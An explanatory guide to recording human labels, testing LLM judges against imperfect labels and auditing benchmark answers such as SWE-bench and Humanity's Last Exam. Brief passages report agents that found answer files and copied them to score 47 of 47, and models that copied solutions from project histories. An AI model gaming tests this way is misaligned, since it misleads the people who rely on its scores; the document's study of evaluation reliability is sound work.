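Mixing human and model labels is often the only affordable way to build a large dataset, and it does little harm if the two stay separable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) report their labelling work. People labelled 41 papers and adjudicated the results, and a language model extracted the same information from 1,603 others. The team gave the two datasets different names, kept the 41 papers out of the large one, and used them to measure the model's accuracy.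 The model agreed with the adjudicated labels slightly better than individual people had agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 against 0.585). A reader who considers 0.606 too low can discount the large dataset and still use the small one.

"Human" and "model" don't cover every case, though. A person may have labelled an item after reading a model's suggestion, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, or chosen the final label after reading a model's reasons, as in Kim and colleagues' study. A person may also have approved a model's label in two seconds. The field should describe the sequence of steps, for example "human, then saw model's answer, no change", and name the model and its version.

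### Formats that hold part of the record

No widely used format holds the whole record, but several hold useful parts of it. Inspect Scout, the open-source library that Dubois and colleagues use for their examples, keeps transcripts in a searchable database and lets an automated scanner cite the messages behind its answer. Its records cover the item, the verdict, the cited passages and the explanation. Because these records describe a scanner's conclusions, a team has to add information about the human labelling, such as the labellers' qualifications, what they could not see, and how they settled conflicts.

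The World Wide Web Consortium has published two general formats that could help. PROV describes where something came from by identifying the things and activities involved and the people or programs responsible. A team could use it to record that L1 produced label A in a session that used packet B and rubric version 2.0, and that label C later replaced label A. PROV has no ready-made terms for a verdict, a confidence level or blinding. The Web Annotation format attaches a comment to an exact passage, which it can identify by quoting the passage and the text on either side. It suits the passages and the rationale and also records the author and date, but it has no standard field for a rubric version or an adjudication.

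Other formats describe datasets as a whole. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, how they collected and labelled the data, and who maintains it. Croissant, a machine-readable format, has additional responsible AI fields for the labelling instructions, the labellers' backgrounds, the number of labels per item and any automated labelling tools. Someone choosing a dataset needs this information, but it doesn't explain why run 0417 failed, because it describes the usual procedure rather than what happened to a particular item.

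Every Eval Ever is a shared schema for reporting the results of AI evaluations, built around models, benchmarks and scores. It makes results from different sources easier to compare, but a team would need to keep the history of the benchmark's reference labels elsewhere.

A team could combine these formats, but a small team may do better with a table that has one row per label and a column for each field above. The team can convert the table later, but it can't reconstruct fields that were never filled in.

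### How rarely researchers document human evaluation

Published papers usually report much less than this. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long passages of machine-written text. They checked each paper for 20 details that another researcher would need to understand or repeat the evaluation. Not every detail applies to every study, but they expected most papers to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported 7. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

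| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| What the labellers rated, such as accuracy or fluency | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of labellers | 77% |
| Guidelines given to the labellers | about 50% |
| Agreement between labellers | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |

Most papers report what the labellers rated and the number of items and labellers. Far fewer report the guidelines, how much the labellers agreed or how the researchers resolved disagreements, which readers also need to interpret a verdict. About half the papers give no guidelines, so nobody outside the team can tell which rules the labellers applied. Among the papers that report a method for resolving disagreements, majority vote was the most common (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and a consensus process (17%).

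Reporting is probably worse than these figures indicate, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague. A single line of instructions could count as guidelines. They also saw no obvious improvement in papers that used human labels to check LLM judges. However, some researchers may have kept records, such as the full guidelines, that they left out of their papers.

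The review's own record of agreement between readers is unclear. Its methods section reports that the people who read the papers had 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions. A sample paragraph, offered as a template for other researchers, gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for what seems to be the same test. The figures may come from different rounds or calculations, but a reader can't tell. The discrepancy is small and hardly affects the findings, but a date and a note on the method beside each figure would have explained it.

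Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar omissions in a wider range of NLP papers from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 labelling tasks. Authors often reported how they recruited labellers and how much those people labelled, but often left out training, adjudication and agreement, especially when the labels served to evaluate a model. Reporting improved over the period but remains uneven. A language model extracted these details, so some entries will contain errors, but the overall pattern matches what Mei and colleagues found by hand.

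### What a full record costs

Most of the fields cost almost nothing per item. The rubric version, the blinding and the labellers' qualifications are usually the same for a whole batch, and software can fill in the date, the identifier and the hash. Writing the rationale takes more labour. At the earlier rate of $70 an hour and half an hour per transcript, one expert's labels for 200 transcripts cost $7,000. Rationales that take two minutes each would add about $470, or 7%. If they double the labelling time, as marking phrases did for Zaidan and colleagues' labellers, they would add $7,000. A short trial would show which estimate is closer.

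A team can reduce the work by asking for a full rationale only where it is likely to matter, for instance on every "fail", every disagreement and every low-confidence label, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, a wrong "pass" that nobody questioned would have no recorded explanation. For an internal test that the team will throw away next week, the batch details and passage numbers may be enough. Mei and colleagues accept that fast-moving teams may reasonably put speed first, but still want minimum documentation for any human evaluation.

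Privacy is a harder problem, because the evidence that justifies a verdict may include a passenger's name, health or payment details. Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering sensitive and personal information out of logs when preparing them, but careless filtering can remove the deciding fact. If software replaces every name with "[name]", a labeller can no longer tell whether the agent opened the wrong passenger's booking. Consistent substitutes such as "Passenger A" and "Passenger B" keep the passengers distinct. The labellers should then judge the edited version, and the hash should be computed from that version, since it is what they saw. If the airline later has to delete the transcript, it can keep the verdict with a note that nobody can check it any more.

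The record can also expose the labellers. A junior employee may hesitate to write that a senior colleague misread the policy if the record names them both, and people who label politically contentious material may face harassment if the file becomes public. Replacing names with codes helps, but the job title "payments compliance officer" still identifies L1 if the airline has only one. The team can publish a broader description, such as "compliance staff", and restrict access to the list that connects codes to people.

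Publishing complete records can also ruin a test, because the test items, correct verdicts and reasons together form an answer key. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents found files containing earlier results and the expected answers, copied the answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tasks. Without access to the files, the same setup scored 68.1%. Public records could inflate scores in a similar way if developers train on them or an agent finds them online.

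An evaluator can publish the rubric, the agreement figures, the labelling procedure and a few complete records from items it no longer uses, and let auditors inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish the hashes of the hidden records on the day it freezes them. The hashes don't reveal the answers, but they let an auditor who later receives the records check that nobody has altered them since.

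## Testing an automated judge against imperfect labels

A team with reference labels can run an LLM judge on the same transcripts and count how often the verdicts match. That count is easy to misread because some of the labels are wrong, the sample may contain very few failures, and the team may already have used the same labels to improve the judge.

### Choosing the test items

Labels used to build a judge can't be used to test it. Suppose an engineer reads 20 transcripts on which the judge and the labellers disagree, adds a sentence to the judge's prompt, and finds that the judge now agrees with the labellers on 12 of them. The new sentence may have fixed a general fault, or it may only fit those 20 transcripts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats even this informal adjustment as cheating and advises teams to tune the judge on items entirely separate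 from those used to measure its errors.

Elaborate tuning may not improve a judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building a judge on four benchmarks with expert grades. The benchmarks covered persuasive essays, biology and attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. The simplest method, a single rubric, cut the average gap between judge and expert by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Automatic prompt optimisation did worse, often because it added noise or overfitted to artificial validation data.

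The single-rubric judge was in several cases at least as accurate as nonexpert graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the comparison with nonexperts was a small pilot, and matching them is a weak standard for specialised biology. Dev and colleagues urge developers to validate a judge against experts in the field before using it.

To test a judge on rare failures, evaluators have to sample them deliberately. If an agent breaks the policy in 4% of runs, a random sample of 200 will contain about eight violations, and a judge that passes everything will agree with 96% of the labels. A judge that catches six of the eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 97% (95% confidence interval).

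A team can sort unlabelled transcripts by something that predicts the correct verdict, such as the judge's own verdict. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) did this for a judge that checked facts in meeting summaries. The judge marked about 79% of the facts as supported by the transcript, so a labeller who always answered "supported" would have agreed with it about 79% of the time on a random sample, but only 50% of the time on a sample split evenly by the judge's verdict. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) propose the same general approach for search results.

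An uneven sample needs weighting, as Im's did. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers check 60 of the passes and 60 of the fails. They confirm all 60 passes but only 30 of the fails. The judge was right on 75% of the sample, but passes are four times as common as fails in the full set, so its estimated accuracy there is 90%. The estimated share of good runs is also 90%, higher than the 80% the judge passed, because half of the fails that reviewers checked were good runs.

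Even if all 60 sampled passes are confirmed, up to 5% of the judge's passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence, which would be 40 runs. If about 100 of the judge's fails are right, it could be missing more than a quarter of the bad runs. Sampling by the judge's verdict is therefore a poor way to look for false passes unless the sample of passes is large.

An end-state check can help to find failures that a judge misses. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. After each run, software checks the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, and many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the data. A judge that reads only transcripts could easily pass such runs, but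 the software check identifies them as failures without a human labeller. Like other end-state checks, these mostly miss how the agent behaved during the run, and only 30 tasks include a grade for its final response.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a bad item that the judge passes, and a false fail is a good item that it fails. One agreement figure combines the two. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write bug-finding programs, publishes the full counts for its judge. Here is one set of 100 decisions on whether to accept an agent's work, compared with the majority of three labellers:

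| | Labellers accepted | Labellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepted** | 59 | 7 |
| **Judge rejected** | 4 | 30 |

The judge agreed with the labellers on 89 of 100 decisions and accepted about as many submissions as they did (66 against 63). But it accepted 7 of the 37 submissions they rejected (19%) and rejected only 4 of the 63 they accepted (6%). If rejected work were ten times as common, the 19% would matter far more than the 89%.

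Lenient judges seem to be common. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged that feedback. Most of the models accepted nearly all of it, correct or not, and models with higher Elo ratings (a ranking based on head-to-head comparisons) weren't reliably better at rejecting bad feedback. Im's judge was also too lenient, passing all 11 forbidden changes.

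Prompting can make a judge stricter. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that its judge had a false positive rate of 0.43. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48. Kappa alone doesn't show how many false positives remained. If the researchers found the bias and measured the improvement on the same labels, 0.48 is probably a little too high.

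Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Researchers test models' grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is meant to be acceptable, and ask people to check the pairs so that they can remove the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines using a language model to check the pairs instead. Such a model should be tested on whether it catches the pairs whose intended label people reject. A model that reproduces the intended labels better than people do will miss those pairs, despite its high overall agreement with the labels.

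Comparing how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other can also mislead. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 answers that AI models gave to users who disagreed with them, and a second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels. One question had four options for what happened to the model's original claim. The judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.52 against 0.54), which suggests the categories were hard for everyone. But when both experts chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, even though those items can't have been so hard for the experts. When the researchers merged the four options into "kept" and "dropped", the judge matched 85.2%, so it may still be good enough for the simpler question.

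### What a judge scores when some labels are wrong

Suppose 90% of the labels on a yes-or-no question are right. A perfect judge will disagree with the other 10%, so it scores 90%. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the labellers', agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

One judge scores 86% against the imperfect labels. Errors in the labels shrink the gap between the two judges from five points to four and make both look less accurate than they are. If one judge's errors resemble the labellers', the scores can rank the judges in the wrong order.

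| Judge | Right | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the labellers' | 95% | 86% |
| Repeats half of the labellers' errors, and errs on another 3% of items | 92% | 92% |
| Repeats all of the labellers' errors and makes no others | 90% | 100% |

A team that picks the judge with the highest score would pick the least accurate one in the table.

A team that doesn't know how the errors overlap can only work out a range for the judge's accuracy. If 90% of the labels are right and the judge agrees with 86% of them, its accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Relabelling the disputed 14% more carefully would narrow the range but, like adjudication, would miss mistakes that the judge and the labels share.

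The relabelling should also be blind. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, labellers reviewed the items on which they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasons, and found many of its labels acceptable. The paper rightly warns against treating this second round as an independent measure of agreement, since a review limited to disputed items can only raise the judge's score.

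Agreement between people isn't a ceiling for a judge's agreement with them, though teams often treat it as one. Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other on 82% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with either of them on 90%. So a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with one another may be more accurate than they are, or it may have learned their shared habits, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures.

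*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied expert ratings of classroom teaching, which are very unreliable labels. By standard metrics, one family of models reached "super-human" results on every rating task. Methods that allowed for errors in the labels revealed spurious correlations, as well as racial biases in both the models and the people. Hardy estimates that using GPT ratings to assist human raters would have made the ratings worse. On some tasks, the other models could have cut human costs by 80% while also reducing bias, but the standard metrics didn't distinguish these tasks from the rest.

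Judges also share errors with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 verdicts that one judge got wrong on HealthBench. Three other judges gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Combining the three did not beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset, though the researchers chose that judge using the same data, which favours it.

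"Wrong" here means different from the reference label, and physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench cases, so some of the judges' shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. A team can look for such mistakes among the items where several judges agree against the label, but correcting only those would shift its labels towards the judges' verdicts.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

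A judge passes 80% of an agent's runs. The team knows from labelled items that the judge passes 95% of good runs and fails 60% of bad ones, which means it passes the other 40% of bad ones. If p is the true share of good runs, then

0.80 = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

Solving this gives p = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%. In 1,000 runs, 727 would be good and 273 bad. The judge would pass 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, for a total of 800. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

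The corrected pass rate of 73% is imprecise. If the 40% comes from 20 false passes among 50 bad runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 55%, and the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 63% to 78% even if the other figures are exact. The correction becomes less reliable, and eventually useless, as the judge's pass rates for good and bad runs approach each other. For a judge that passes 95% of good runs and 90% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate changes the corrected rate by 20 points.

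Errors in the labels also carry over to the corrected rate. "Good" and "bad" in the formula are the labellers' verdicts, so 73% estimates the pass rate they would have given if they had read every run. Suppose the labellers wrongly fail 10% of good runs and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. A labelled rate of 73% then corresponds to a true rate of about 78%. If they instead pass every good run and 20% of the bad ones, because the agent's confident closing messages fool them, the true rate is about 66%. The same formula can correct for these errors, but only if someone knows the labellers' error rates, and finding those requires better labels.

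Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one set of judge error rates to compare two models can point to the wrong winner with high apparent confidence. Suppose 70% of agent A's runs are good and 65% of agent B's are. The judge passes 95% of good runs from both agents, but it passes 40% of A's bad runs and 70% of B's because B writes more persuasive messages. The observed pass rates are then about 79% for A and 86% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A, which is right, and 84% for B, which is 19 points too high. A larger set of runs would make the wrong answer look more certain. The team needs labelled runs from both agents to estimate the judge's error rates for each.

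### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a related method that also works for averages of scores. It starts with the judge's average over a large set of items, then subtracts the judge's average error on a small random sample that people have labeled.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 runs. People label another 200 random runs from the same agent and find that the judge gave 22 false passes and 8 false fails. On net, the judge passed 14 runs too many, or 7% of the sample, so the corrected pass rate is again 73%.

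The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of the pass rate with a margin of error of about 6.1 points. Adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts reduces the margin to about 5.6 points, roughly what 240 labels would have given without the judge. If the judge had made only seven false passes and three false fails, the estimate would have been as precise as one from nearly 600 labels alone. So a mediocre judge saves little labelling once its bias is corrected.

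*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives some rules for deciding whether the method is worthwhile. The method helps more when there are many judge verdicts for each human label, such as 1,000 verdicts and 50 labels. A judge is too poor to use if its squared correlation with the labels is below 0.2; in the example above, it is about 0.34. The accompanying software needs at least 15 human labels to report a corrected figure, but most decisions will need many more.

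The sample has to be random. If a team deliberately includes extra fails, it must weight them before averaging the errors. Like Rogan and Gladen's correction, the method estimates the labellers' average rather than the true one.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team may want to know whether a judge can replace people, not just how far its pass rate is off. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no answer based on whether the judge matches a group of labellers as well as its own members do. The test needs at least three labellers and usually 50 to 100 items. For verdicts such as pass and fail, it works like this:

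1. Leave out one labeller, A. For each item, find the share of the remaining labellers who gave the judge's verdict and the share who gave A's.
2. Count the percentage of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as A's, and the percentage on which A's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's percentage, because people cost more than a judge.
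4. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's percentage is significantly higher than A's reduced one.
5. Repeat this for every labeller, with a correction for running several related tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the labellers.

For example, take 100 transcripts and labellers A, B and C. The judge and A give the same verdict on 80. On another four, B and C disagree, so the judge and A each match one of them, which brings the number of ties to 84. On the remaining 16, B and C agree with the judge seven times and with A nine times. Ties count for both, so the judge's percentage is 91% and A's is 93%. The judge wins easily with an allowance of 20 points but only narrowly with 10, where the correction for several tests could reverse the result.

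Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for online workers. They set it highest for experts because experts cost the most, but this lets a judge fall furthest behind the people whose labels a team has most reason to trust. A hospital might prefer no allowance.

They tried six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. Success depended on the question. All the models they tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on features involving colour, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with features involving shape, such as irregular borders. Newer models may well do better, but passing on one question would still be weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

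Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of one more labeller from the same group, on the same kind of item. It doesn't show that the group is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical verdicts, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the labellers' majority verdict. A judge that copies all the majority's mistakes therefore scores higher than one that corrects them. They also warn that someone could misuse the test by choosing weak labellers for the comparison.

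Even a judge that never fails a transcript can pass the basic test. Suppose three labellers all pass the same 95 transcripts and all fail the other five. A judge that passes all 100 ties with each labeller on 95 and loses on five. It therefore does at least as well as each labeller on 95% of transcripts, while each labeller does at least as well as the judge on 100%. With an allowance of 10 points, that is a statistically significant win for the judge against all three, although it caught none of the five bad transcripts. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for lopsided labels, and a team looking for rare violations should use it or report false passes separately.

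*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay scoring, uses the test only alongside ordinary agreement measures because few independent researchers have validated it.

### Labellers who share few items

To save money, many teams have most transcripts labelled by only one person. They can then measure precisely how well the judge agrees with people, but not how well people agree with one another.

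Suppose labellers truly agree 75% of the time, and a judge, measured on hundreds of items, agrees with them 68% of the time, so the judge is the worse labeller. But if the labellers have only 20 items in common, their measured agreement will be 65% or lower about one time in five, and the team will conclude that the judge is better. It will be 85% or higher about as often, which could lead another team to reject a judge that is as good as its labellers.

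The set of answers that every annotator labels can be small. *The Culture Within* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of cultural norms, had three people label 35 answers each, but only 20 answers had labels from all three. Two LLM judges each matched the majority label on 18 of those 20. This 90% agreement has a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

When labellers overlap little, it is also hard to tell their error patterns apart. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates each person's errors much as Dawid and Skene's method does. With one expert and one online worker, the two estimated patterns were barely distinguishable. The method needed at least two people of each kind to tell them apart.

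The Alternative Annotator Test can run on partly overlapping labels, but the comparison becomes weak. One dataset that Calderon and colleagues used had 13 labellers and an average of 2.26 labels per item, so leaving one person out often left just one other to compare with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), whose team includes all three inventors of the test, introduced a successor called *AltRA-Test*. They say the original test requires the same people to label every item, and that 11 of their 20 datasets don't meet this condition.

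Their version doesn't require knowing who gave which label. It draws items at random, with repeats allowed, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one label per item with the judge's verdict and calculates alpha again. This is repeated many times, and the judge passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in more than 95% of the draws. By default the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

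This test works better on the judge that passes everything. The three labellers in that example agreed perfectly, so the margin is zero. Replacing one of them with the judge lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48, so the judge fails.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on the 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The second approach is risky to copy because a test that wrongly approves a bad judge 5% of the time could do so up to 23% of the time if a team tries five unrelated prompts on the same labels and keeps any that passes.

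About 100 items were often enough for the test. But every item needs at least three human labels, so the test would use only 20 of the 65 answers in *The Culture Within*. It also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the labellers, because those mistakes raise alpha. If few of a team's transcripts have more than one label, the best use of its next 200 labels is probably to have two more people each label the same 100 transcripts that already have one label, rather than to label 200 new ones.

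### When to test the judge again

A test result applies to one model, prompt and rubric version, and to runs like those in the sample. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that scores can move when the judge changes, even if the answers stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, found that providers can alter a judge without notice and that a model can disappear mid-study. The judges also differed greatly in how harshly they scored, which the usual agreement statistics didn't reveal.

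A team can keep a fixed set of labelled transcripts and run every new version of the judge on it. Suppose the set has 150 good runs and 50 bad ones. The old judge passed 6 bad runs and failed 16 good ones. After an update, it passes 14 bad runs and fails 8 good ones. Both versions agree with the labels on 178 of the 200 runs, so a team that tracked only agreement would see no change. But if 70% of an agent's runs are good, the agent's reported pass rate would rise from 66% to 75% without any change in the agent.

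The fixed set becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to choose between prompts, because the winner is partly the prompt that happens to suit those 200 transcripts. The set therefore needs fresh items from time to time. If the rubric changes, the team has to update the affected labels before the judge's score means anything. A new agent also needs new labelled runs, since its mistakes may be easier or harder for the judge to spot.

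## Correcting labels after they have been published

Any large reference standard probably contains some wrong labels, and people find many of them only after they start using the standard. Whoever corrects them must decide which other labels to check and what to do about scores already published.

### How errors come to light

The first sign of faulty labels is often a group of items that strong systems keep failing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in open-source software, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks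 that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Three experts had independently reviewed every task in 2024, when OpenAI chose the 500 tasks to avoid such problems.

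Users can also find errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, designed to be too hard for the models of the time. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, checked 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions using its own agent and outside experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

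Selecting questions that models fail tends to increase the share with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. Models fail 20% of the questions with correct official answers but 98% of the other 50, because a correct response to those is marked wrong. Keeping only the failed questions leaves 190 with correct official answers and 49 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong official answers rises from 5% to about 20%.

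The third route is a planned audit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review of the mathematics benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June release corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350.

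### Why it matters which labels get checked

Suppose a team has 100 airline runs, each with a yes-or-no label, and uses them to test two LLM judges. Judge A matches 84 labels and judge B matches 81. A full audit then finds that five labels are wrong. Judge A had matched four of them and judge B had matched the fifth.

| Runs | A, old labels | B, old labels | A, new labels | B, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
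| 95 with unchanged labels | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 where B had been right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 where A had been right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total matches | 84 | 81 | 81 | 84 |

Correcting five labels reverses the order of the judges. But if the team had favoured judge A and checked only the 16 labels that A disagreed with, it would have found one of the five errors, and A would have led by 85 to 80. Checking only the 19 labels that B disagreed with would have uncovered the other four and put B ahead by 85 to 80. Every correction in either partial audit would have been right, but the winner would have depended on which labels the team checked.

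Checking every label that at least one judge disputes would find all five errors here. It would miss any wrong label that both judges agree with, so the team should also check a random sample of the undisputed ones.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a one-sided audit of this kind in *DeepFact*. Their fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, agreed with 159 of 188 labels in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, so its measured accuracy was 84.6%. They reviewed only the 29 disagreements and estimated the agent's true accuracy at 94.7%. If 5% of the 159 labels the agent matched are also wrong, the agent is wrong on those claims too, and the estimate falls to about 90%. The estimate also seems to count the agent as correct in all 12 cases where SciFact's evidence didn't support its label, although a poorly supported label can still be correct.

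OpenAI's choice of 138 difficult tasks has a similar limitation. It was a good way to find tests that reject working code but a poor way to find tests that accept broken code. The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks. It represents about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

### What the main audits found and who ran them

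After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who made the final decisions judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and their review put the number at 249. The other 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny, so the 30% estimate assumes the filter missed few broken tasks.

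The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, so even on the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. It could have done so because some tests were too lenient or because it guessed unstated requirements, but it may also have seen the answers, so passing a broken task can be a warning sign. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. In the earlier audit, OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

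*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts decided whether to keep the item. For repairable items, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose or combined them. Only 668 items were kept unchanged. Another 1,143 were revised, some because of formatting faults or errors in the worked solution rather than a wrong answer. The remaining 689 form a separate "uncertain" group, each with a note on the expertise needed to settle it.

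| Set | Auditor | Items examined closely | Result | Auditor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 | 59.4% of the 138 faulty | Selected the set, and makes models tested on it |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 of 731 | 200 or 249 broken | Had recommended the set, and makes models tested on it |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 | 135 corrected, 12 removed | Developed the set with OpenAI's funding |
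| Humanity's Last Exam, part | FutureHouse | 321 | About 30% contradicted by published research | Builds research agents, and used one in the audit |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all | Alibaba and its Qwen team | 2,500 | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | Makes models that compete on such tests |

An organization's interest in a result affects what readers should check, but it doesn't make the result wrong. OpenAI could conveniently blame faulty tests for slow progress on SWE-bench Verified. But it also disclosed that its own model had seen some of the solutions, and five months later it retracted its advice, even though neither step helped its reputation.

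Epoch AI's count is more credible because it had to admit errors in its own work. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. But the correction didn't obviously favour OpenAI. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. A model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic led the corrected set at its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

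The results for *HLE-Verified* are harder to interpret. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Successful corrections would raise scores in this way, but Zhai and colleagues also used models to flag suspicious items and suggest repairs, so some labels may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. Experts could test this by solving a random sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's answer.

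### The audit-then-score protocol

Correcting labels needn't wait for an occasional large audit. Huang and colleagues propose a routine called audit-then-score, in which every system tested on a benchmark can challenge its labels. They built it for research reports written by AI, where a single claim can take an expert hours to verify. The benchmark stores each claim with a label (supported, inconclusive or contradictory) and a written rationale. The protocol then works like this:

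1. The system under test, called the challenger, gives a verdict on every claim, with its evidence and reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it submits a challenge.
3. An auditor, who can be a person or another AI system, compares the challenger's rationale with the stored one and accepts the challenge if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The accepted challenges replace the old labels and rationales in a new version of the benchmark.
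5. The challenger receives its score on the new version.

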